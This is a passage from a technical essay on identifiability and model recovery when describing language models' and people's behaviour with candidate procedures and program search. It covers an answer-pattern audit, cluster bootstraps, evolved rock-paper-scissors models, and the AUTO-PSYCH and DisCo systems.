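Luo and colleagues checked all 16 combinations of these four additions. In every combination that left out at least one addition, at least one faulty procedure remained in the same class as the ideal one.

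More problems of the same kind would not distinguish between procedures in the same class. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of identification in economics, makes the general point that researchers have to establish whether a quantity is identified before they estimate it. If the data cannot determine the quantity, no estimator will reliably approach its true value, however large the sample.

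The last row of the table is less informative than it looks. Responding selectively is defined by the answers in all 36 cells, so a record of all 36 must show whether a procedure that makes no random choices responds selectively. The audit's useful results are those for smaller records.

### The smallest sufficient record

The audit can also search for the smallest test that distinguishes every faulty procedure from the ideal one. For each faulty procedure, it lists the cells where the two give different answers. It then looks for the smallest set of cells that includes at least one from every list.

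Two cells are enough, and 26 pairs work. Each of these pairs combines a written answer after the answer-changing edit with a candidate-scoring answer after the neutral edit. For example, if the first cell uses the second lettering, it exposes the inert procedure, the fixed letter, the lettering shortcut and the procedure that succeeds only under scoring, and the second cell exposes the other two.

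Such a short test separates the ideal procedure from the six faulty ones, but it cannot tell all the faulty ones apart, since the inert procedure and the one that succeeds only under scoring give the same two answers. The test also depends heavily on the list. A lettering shortcut that worked under the first two letterings, instead of only the first, would pass the test in the example, although testing all 36 cells would reveal it.

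### Why the proportions of a mixture stay hidden

Luo and colleagues also tested a mixture that behaves like the ideal procedure at a set rate and like the inert one otherwise. With all 36 cells, the analyser distinguished the mixture from all seven pure procedures but could not recover the exact rate. They describe this as a limit on what can be learned from the observations, because mixtures that produce the same observed behaviour are equivalent by construction.

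Suppose the record contains one answer per cell, and only some answers follow the edit. A mixture that is ideal 40% of the time could have produced this record, as could one that is ideal 60% of the time. An estimator uses only the record, so it must return the same rate for both mixtures and cannot be exactly right about both.

The limit is less strict if researchers can observe the mixture repeatedly, because the share of correct answers after the answer-changing edit then approaches the true rate. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) restates a 1968 theorem by Yakowitz and Spragins that gives the general condition. The proportions of a mixture can be recovered if and only if its components are linearly independent, which means no component's distribution of observations is a weighted sum of the others'.

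Whether this condition holds can depend on what the researcher keeps from each run. Suppose one language model selects either the ideal or the inert procedure at the start of each run, with equal probability. A second selects, also with equal probability, either the procedure that fails under scoring or the one that succeeds only under scoring. After the answer-changing edit, both models are correct half the time under each readout, so these percentages cannot distinguish them. A researcher who keeps the paired answers from each run can tell them apart, because the first model's two answers are either both right or both wrong, while the second model always gets exactly one right.

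Luo and colleagues always took a language model's most likely answer, so repeating a question would add no information. They would need new problems to estimate a rate.

### Two language models take the test

The researchers ran the full test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two small language models from 2024. They used 24 problems, which they call clusters because each comes with all its versions. Each model answered every problem in 36 cells, giving 1,728 answers in total. The researchers grouped these into 576 units, each containing one model's answers to the three versions of a problem under one lettering and one readout.

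The language models answered the original correctly in 232 units (40%) and responded selectively in 32 of those (14%). In those 232 units, they kept their answer after the neutral edit 92% of the time but gave the new correct answer after the answer-changing edit only 17% of the time. Neither language model got all 36 cells right on any problem.

The two readouts differed mainly in how often they produced a valid answer. Llama's written answers were invalid in 140 of 144 units and Qwen's in 38, while candidate scoring produced five invalid units in total. The researchers limited written answers to eight tokens (words or word fragments), which may have cut off some replies. The two readouts agreed in all 394 cases where both gave a valid answer. The second readout therefore showed whether the language models could answer in the required format, but provided no evidence that they reasoned differently.

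The low rate of updating could also arise because the language models avoid answering UNKNOWN, which was the correct answer after the answer-changing edit in all 24 problems. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a second set of 48 problems that covered all six possible changes of answer equally, and restricted the written answers to valid letters. The language models answered 62.0% of the originals correctly and responded selectively in 32.4% of units. On a further set with different vocabulary, the corresponding figures were 64.6% and 33.1%.

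This gap of about 30 points, which Luo and colleagues emphasise, is weak evidence of a shortcut because a selective response requires three correct answers instead of one. A language model that got each version right 62% of the time, with independent errors, would respond selectively in 24% of units. The contrast between 92% and 17% in the first set is more informative because it shows which answers went wrong.

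The researchers estimated uncertainty with a cluster bootstrap. They drew 24 problems at random from the original 24, allowing repeats, kept all the answers to each drawn problem, and recalculated the results. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing whole problems matters because answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. The rate of selective responses across all 576 units was 5.6%, with an interval from 2.6% to 9.0%. Treating the units as independent would give a narrower interval, from about 3.7% to 7.4%.

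Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested this bootstrap on simulated data with about 30 texts per person. The bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time at every sample size tested, up to 50 people, and less than 90% of the time with fewer than 20 people. Luo and colleagues had 24 problems with 24 units each.

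The bootstrap also fails for the result that no problem was fully correct, because resampling from only failures always gives only failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the standard formula has the same defect and recommend Bayesian intervals for small tests.

### Comparing the audit with simulation

Unlike the confusion matrix from a model recovery test, the audit has no sampling error and does not depend on a fitting program. It covers every declared procedure in every cell, and its class counts are exact. It can therefore prove that a test is inadequate before anyone collects answers from a model.

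But the audit provides little information about the effects of noise or how much data a test needs. Suppose a language model reasons ideally but makes random errors in 10% of cells. It would get all 36 cells right on only 2% of problems, and would have about a one-in-three chance of failing all 48 attempts. The two-cell test is easier. This language model would pass it 81% of the time, but one that guessed at random would pass 11% of the time. Choosing between such tests requires error rates, which a simulation can estimate.

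Researchers who fit equations to biological and physical systems use both kinds of analysis. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) says that the exact analysis must come first but does not guarantee good estimates from limited or noisy data. *A Data-Assimilation-Augmented Optimization Framework for Parameter Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the second step, which is to simulate 1,000 noisy data sets and refit the equations to each.

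Neither method covers undeclared procedures, and Qwen and Llama may well have followed some. Luo and colleagues compared each language model's answers to the same version of a problem, with the same readout, across the six letterings. After they filtered out invalid answers, 176 groups of answers remained. The answer kept the same meaning under every lettering in 18 groups and was always the same letter in 17. In the other 80% of groups, both the meaning and the letter varied. Only one declared procedure, the lettering shortcut, is designed to produce this pattern, and it does so only after the answer-changing edit. The language models may have combined weak evidence about the answer with a preference for certain letters, much as they may have done with slot machines.

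An undeclared shortcut could pass the full test. In the problem about Tom, the word "baker" appears in both a fact and a rule until the edit removes it from the fact. A procedure that answered TRUE when the word appeared in both places and UNKNOWN otherwise would be right in all 36 cells. Because the audit compares only answers, it would put this procedure in the same class as the ideal one. Only a different kind of problem would expose the shortcut, such as one that includes the fact that Tom is not a baker.

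Looking inside the language model might not show which procedure it uses either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of their inner workings. They found that several explanations fitted the same network equally well.

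## Candidate models written by a program search

Several of the comparisons so far left out a plausible explanation, such as a habit, a belief that payouts never drift, or a refusal to forgive a defection. Researchers can now have a language model write candidates as short programs, fit and score each program on the data, and have the language model revise those that did well. After hundreds of proposals, the search often finds a program that fits better than the textbook formulas. Such a search is less likely than a short list to miss the right explanation, but it makes a recovery test harder to run because the candidates aren't known in advance.

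### Evolving programs for rock-paper-scissors

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare people with four language models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B. Each game of rock-paper-scissors lasted 300 rounds. A win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The opponents were 15 programmed bots. Seven followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats their own previous one. The other eight predicted the player's next move from patterns in earlier moves and played the move that would beat it.

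The human data came from an earlier study of 411 people. Each language model played every bot 20 times, for a total of 90,000 choices. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and exploited the bots' patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

To explain these differences, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a program search tool, with Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the programs. The search started from a program that plays each move a third of the time. At each step, Gemini received a parent program, some earlier programs and their scores, and proposed an edit. The search then fitted the new program's parameters (at most ten) and scored it on cross-validated likelihood and simplicity.

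BIC would not have measured simplicity here, because every program gets the same ten parameter slots and so the same penalty. Wang and colleagues used Halstead effort instead, a software engineering measure of how hard code is to understand:

effort = (η₁/2) · (N₂/η₂) · (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(η₁ + η₂)

Here N₁ and N₂ count the operators (such as + and =) and the operands (such as Q and r) in the code, and η₁ and η₂ count the distinct operators and operands. The measure depends on how someone writes the code as well as on what it does. Ignoring brackets, the Rescorla–Wagner update has an effort of 84 when written as Q = Q + α(r − Q) and 99 when written as Q = (1 − α)Q + αr, although the two are the same rule.

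### What the programs remember about the opponent

Wang and colleagues ran the search three times for each data set. Many programs fitted about equally well, so the researchers analysed the simplest one whose likelihood was within 0.005 of the best. Every program they chose combines learned values for the three moves with some record of what the opponent tends to play.

| Player | Numbers in the value table | Numbers in the opponent model | Learns about moves it did not play |
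|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 3 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 9 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 9 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 27 | Yes |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 | Yes |

An opponent model with three numbers tracks how often the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors. One with nine tracks these frequencies separately for each of the opponent's possible previous moves, and one with 27 tracks them for each pair of previous moves. A value table with 27 numbers gives each move a value for each combination of the two players' last moves. Wang and colleagues conclude from the third column that the stronger language models won more because they kept more complex models of their opponents than people did.

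The 0.005 margin allows a large loss of fit. The likelihood here is an average probability per choice, which was 0.491 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over the roughly 45,000 choices used for evaluation, a drop from 0.491 to 0.486 lowers the log-likelihood by about 460. BIC would require an extra parameter to raise it by only 5.4. The rule can therefore discard a mechanism despite overwhelming statistical evidence for it, so a mechanism's absence from the human program is weak evidence that people lack it.

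The human program also describes an average across people. Most people played a single game, so the researchers fitted one set of parameters to everyone. If some people tracked the opponent's sequences and others only noticed that it often played rock, a single simple program might fit the whole group best. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore individual differences and that expert players might model opponents in more depth.

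### Two programs that always agree

The size of the opponent model is also a poor measure of how much a program knows about the opponent, because the value table can hold the same knowledge. Take two programs that look quite different. The counting program estimates the probability of each opponent move and works out what each of its own moves should earn. The value program has no opponent model. After each round, it moves the value of every move, including the two it did not play, towards what that move would have earned:

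counting: P(o) ← P(o) + α(1 − P(o)) for the move o just seen, and P(o) ← P(o) − αP(o) for the others

value: Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(payoff of a against o − Q(a))

Suppose both programs start by treating the opponent's moves as equally likely, so each of their own moves is worth 0.67 points. With α = 0.2, if the opponent plays rock, the counting program raises the probability of rock to 0.467 and lowers the other two to 0.267. Paper is then worth 3 × 0.467 − 0.267 = 1.13 points, rock 0.53 and scissors 0.33. The value program moves paper's value a fifth of the way from 0.67 to 3, which also gives 1.13. It also gives 0.53 for rock and 0.33 for scissors. The two programs assign the same values after every possible sequence of moves, because an expected payoff is a weighted sum of the probabilities and both programs average with the same weights.

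Changing the rules could separate the counting and value programs, which no amount of data from this game could do. If the experimenter announces that ties now pay 5 points, the counting program recalculates at once and rates rock higher, at 2.87 points to paper's 2.47. The value program still rates paper higher until it has experienced the new payoffs. Wang and colleagues tested one of their programs on games with different payoffs, but they multiplied every payoff by ten, so the counting and value programs would have agreed in those games too.

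The same reasoning applies to the programs in the table. A value table with 27 numbers that also learns about unplayed moves can work as an opponent model that takes both players' last moves into account. The programs for all three stronger language models have such a value table. The human program has a value table of the same size but updates only the value of the move it played, so it learns more slowly. This difference could explain much of the gap in win rates without any difference in the opponent models.

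The bots' rules support the same conclusion. The stronger language models outperformed people by the most against two bots that choose each move based on their own last move and who won that round. Gemini's nine-number model uses only the bot's last move, so it predicts these bots well only while the same outcome keeps repeating. The value table also includes the player's last move, so it can learn either bot's full rule.

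Even the three numbers in the human program are ambiguous. In the printed code they are a running average of the opponent's moves, and a fitted parameter sets how fast old moves fade. The numbers reflect the opponent's overall preferences if old moves fade slowly, but only its last move if they fade at the maximum rate.

### The checks that Wang and colleagues ran

Neither the paper nor its appendices report a search on synthetic data from known programs. The researchers replayed the recorded games, drawing a move from the fitted program at each round, and the win rates came close to the real ones. But the program received the real history before every move, so this was not the free-running simulation that a posterior predictive check needs. Because the bots are also programs, the researchers could have run that simulation by having the fitted programs play against the bots for 300 rounds.

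They also checked how common the main ideas were among the programs that best combined fit and simplicity for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all of these programs included learned values, and most of those that fitted well included opponent models. The search kept returning to these ideas, which could be because they suit the data or because Gemini, which wrote the programs, tends to use them. In the printed prompt, the researchers tell Gemini that it is a renowned expert in behavioural game theory and ask for models of human behaviour, even though four of the five data sets came from language models.

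A more direct test would simulate players whose opponent models have 3, 9 or 27 numbers. Each player would face the same bots as the language models, and the researchers would run the full search, including the final selection rule, on its choices. They could then tabulate the true size of the opponent model against the size in the selected program. Grouping the programs by size makes a confusion matrix possible even though the search can write an unlimited number of programs. The test should also simulate the value program, which has no opponent model, to measure how often the search wrongly selects a program with one. Each simulated data set needs its own search, so the test would take a lot of computation. With 20 searches per row, an entry near 0.5 would have a standard error of 0.11.

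### Measuring success without a list

A researcher who doesn't want to fix the classes beforehand can compare predictions. If the generating program gives a choice the probability p and the discovered program gives it p̂, the root mean squared error over n test inputs is

RMSE = √(Σ(p − p̂)²/n)

An error of zero means that the programs agree on those inputs. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) similarly aims for programs that choose the same actions as the agent they describe and are as short as possible. This kind of recovery, called predictive recovery, is enough for forecasting behaviour, but the counting and value programs would get a perfect score on each other's data.

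Structural recovery means that the discovered program contains the right mechanism. Comparing the code line by line would be too strict, because the two ways of writing the Rescorla–Wagner update would count as different. Someone therefore has to decide which parts matter and find them in the code, which is easy to get wrong. For example, Wang and colleagues list a tendency to repeat moves as a feature of the Gemini 2.5 Flash program, but the only repetition bias in the printed program makes it less likely to repeat a move.

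New experiments are a compromise between the two, since programs that agree on the original inputs may disagree on others. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) give real cases in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They searched for programs that reproduce the wrong answers of people and language models to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, where a solver sees a few example pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The search reproduced about half of the wrong answers. For 1.7% of the human errors it reproduced, the programs got every example right and differed from the official rule only on the test grid, so the examples alone could not have shown which rule was correct.

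Programs can also remain tied on the test because they give the same answer. The search found a median of two programs for each distinct human error it could reproduce, and researchers would need further puzzles to tell which program, if any, describes what the person did.

### Removing a theory and searching for it again

In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested recovery with an open set of candidate models. Their system asks people, not language models, which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the candidate models, design experiments, recruit participants online and analyse their answers.

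The system works in two nested loops. The outer loop proposes 100 to 300 pairs of sequences and keeps those that should best distinguish the current candidates. If one candidate gives the left sequence a 90% chance of being chosen and an equally likely candidate gives it 10%, one answer removes about half of the uncertainty between them. If both give it 70%, the answer removes none. In the inner loop, one agent looks for mismatches between the best candidate and the data, and another writes new candidates to correct them.

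The starting set contains four theories from the psychological literature. In these theories, people judge a sequence by how easy it is to compress, how much more likely a fair coin is to produce it than a more regular process is, whether its longest run is typical, or how closely it resembles a mental picture of randomness. For the recovery test, Prystawski and colleagues removed one of the four, used it to generate the participants' answers, and let the system run three rounds of experiments. They then calculated the RMSE between the removed theory and the best candidate found, over all pairs of sequences of up to eight flips. If all lengths from one to eight count, that is about 130,000 pairs, far more than the system could have tested.

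They repeated the test with four "alien" theories that do not fit human psychology. These treat a sequence as more random if it has more heads, fewer heads, longer runs of the same outcome, or a greater imbalance between heads and tails. With five replicates for each of the eight theories, the test took 40 runs.

The best candidate consistently came closer to the truth than the best remaining starting theory fitted to the same data. Recovery seemed better for the alien theories than for the removed ones. Prystawski and colleagues plot the errors but do not state them in the text. They say the system reliably recovers the true theory, but they measured only the winner's predictions and did not count how often it had the right mechanism.

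Their Appendix B repeats the test without the inner loop. The system still sometimes beat the starting theories, but much less reliably, so criticising the current best candidate seems to matter a great deal for recovery. The loop also raises false alarms because it runs eight checks at the 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the checks were independent, a perfect candidate would fail at least one 34% of the time. A false alarm mainly wastes a revision, because a new candidate must still fit better to be selected.

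### Three runs, three kinds of winner

The experiments with real participants show why predictive recovery doesn't guarantee structural recovery. Prystawski and colleagues ran the whole system three times, with 40 people in each of three rounds per run. The winning model in the first run compares a sequence's share of heads and rate of alternation with a mental prototype. The second run ended in a tie between two models in which each flip or run of flips adds evidence of randomness, discounted by distance from a prototype. The winning model in the third run uses Bayesian reasoning, with a penalty for sequences that are too evenly balanced.

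These four programs make similar predictions, with an RMSE of at most 0.092 between any two. When 40 people judge a pair of sequences, the standard error of the share who choose the left one is about 0.08, so a typical disagreement between the programs is hard to detect from a single pair. Pooling all the judgements, roughly 11,000, did separate the programs. The prototype program from the first run had a predictive log score 102 points higher than the Bayesian one, with a standard error of 17. A researcher with only the third run's data would have published the weaker explanation.

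The outer loop could have helped, but it can only choose experiments for which existing candidates make different predictions. The prototype program and the Bayesian program came from different runs, so the system never searched for pairs of sequences that would separate them. If none of the candidates in a run contains the true mechanism, the experiment that would best reveal it may appear uninformative.

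In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) propose using brain recordings to choose between programs that predict the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for the discovered mechanisms in the internal activity of language models. That might distinguish the counting program from the value program, since only the counting program needs to represent the opponent's next move.

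### Luck in a large search

Searching through many programs also increases the chance of selecting one that scored well by luck. If 200 programs are equally good and their scores differ only through independent noise, the best score will be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. The effect is smaller in practice because related programs make similar errors, but it still grows as the search runs longer.

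Testing each winner on data that played no part in selecting it corrects for this. Prystawski and colleagues refitted each winner to the data from the two runs that had not produced it. The first run's winner still beat the best starting theory by 79 points, with a standard error of 16. The third run's winner beat it by only 22, with a standard error of 18, so its advantage may have been luck. Wang and colleagues set aside half of their games but used them to choose among the three searches and to apply the 0.005 rule, so the reported likelihoods are probably slightly too high.

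New tasks are a harder test than new games of the same kind. Wang and colleagues used the same 15 bots for the search and the evaluation, so a program could do well by fitting the situations those bots create. Running the search on games against ten of the bots and testing the resulting programs on games against the other five would check for this.

A search can also find a program that reads the choice it is supposed to predict. Such a program gets a perfect likelihood but explains nothing, and testing it on new participants would not expose the problem, since it could read their choices too. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, a search that checks for this by corrupting the later part of the data and rejecting any program whose earlier predictions change.

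### Textbook answers and familiar forms

A theory removed from the starting set may still be in the training data of the language model that writes the candidates. The four starting theories for coin flips come from papers published between 1972 and 2018, which were very probably in Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data. The model might therefore reproduce a missing theory from its training, even if the search would not have found it from the data alone. The same applies to Wang and colleagues' search, because learned values and opponent models are standard ideas in the study of games.

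Alien theories solve this problem because no textbook recommends them, whereas a new task doesn't if the textbook answer also covers it. The system's success with alien theories in the coin-flip test is good evidence that it can learn from data. But these theories are also very simple, as Prystawski and colleagues point out, and the system's prompt shows the language model how to use a count of heads as a feature. The removed theories are familiar and fairly complicated, so comparing the two groups can't separate the benefit of familiarity from that of simplicity. The test lacks an alien theory as complicated as the textbook ones, which would be closer to the situation of a researcher studying a language model with an unknown strategy.

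A search can also stay too close to its starting point. Kwon and colleagues ran DisCo on three human tasks, starting from either an almost empty program or a textbook model. The table gives the average BIC on new participants over five runs.

| Task | Textbook model alone | Search from an empty program | Search from the textbook model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
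| Memory | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

For planning, the textbook model is the better of two that were tried. Starting the search from the textbook model helped in the planning task but hurt in the other two tasks. In the learning task, one of the five runs ended with a higher BIC than the textbook model had at the start. It takes little effort to run a search from several starting points and check whether the result depends on them.

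LeGris and colleagues measured the bias of their search. It edits a correct program and deletes any lines that no longer matter, so it can shorten programs but never lengthen them. On puzzles with handwritten reference programs, the programs that reproduced human errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. Some of this difference may reflect people oversimplifying, and some could come from the search. When they ran the same search on correct answers, the programs came out 5.2% shorter, which leaves about 14 percentage points for the errors themselves. They also tried every possible single-line edit, more than 16 million in total. The search, with only 15 proposals per error, had found 89% of the programs that this exhaustive method matched to human errors.

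AUTO-PSYCH also favours familiar forms. Prystawski and colleagues describe its discoveries as mostly conservative revisions of the starting theories, and suspect that their instructions may have been too cautious. The prompts encourage the language model to refine existing ideas and forbid it to combine several mechanisms in one candidate. Each of the four alien theories uses a single mechanism, so testing on them could not show how much this rule harms recovery. In the gambling tasks, language models seemed to combine learned values with habits and a preference for the first option. A recovery test for such subjects should include data simulated from models with two or more mechanisms, because a search limited to one mechanism per candidate would have to fit their combined effects with a single mechanism.
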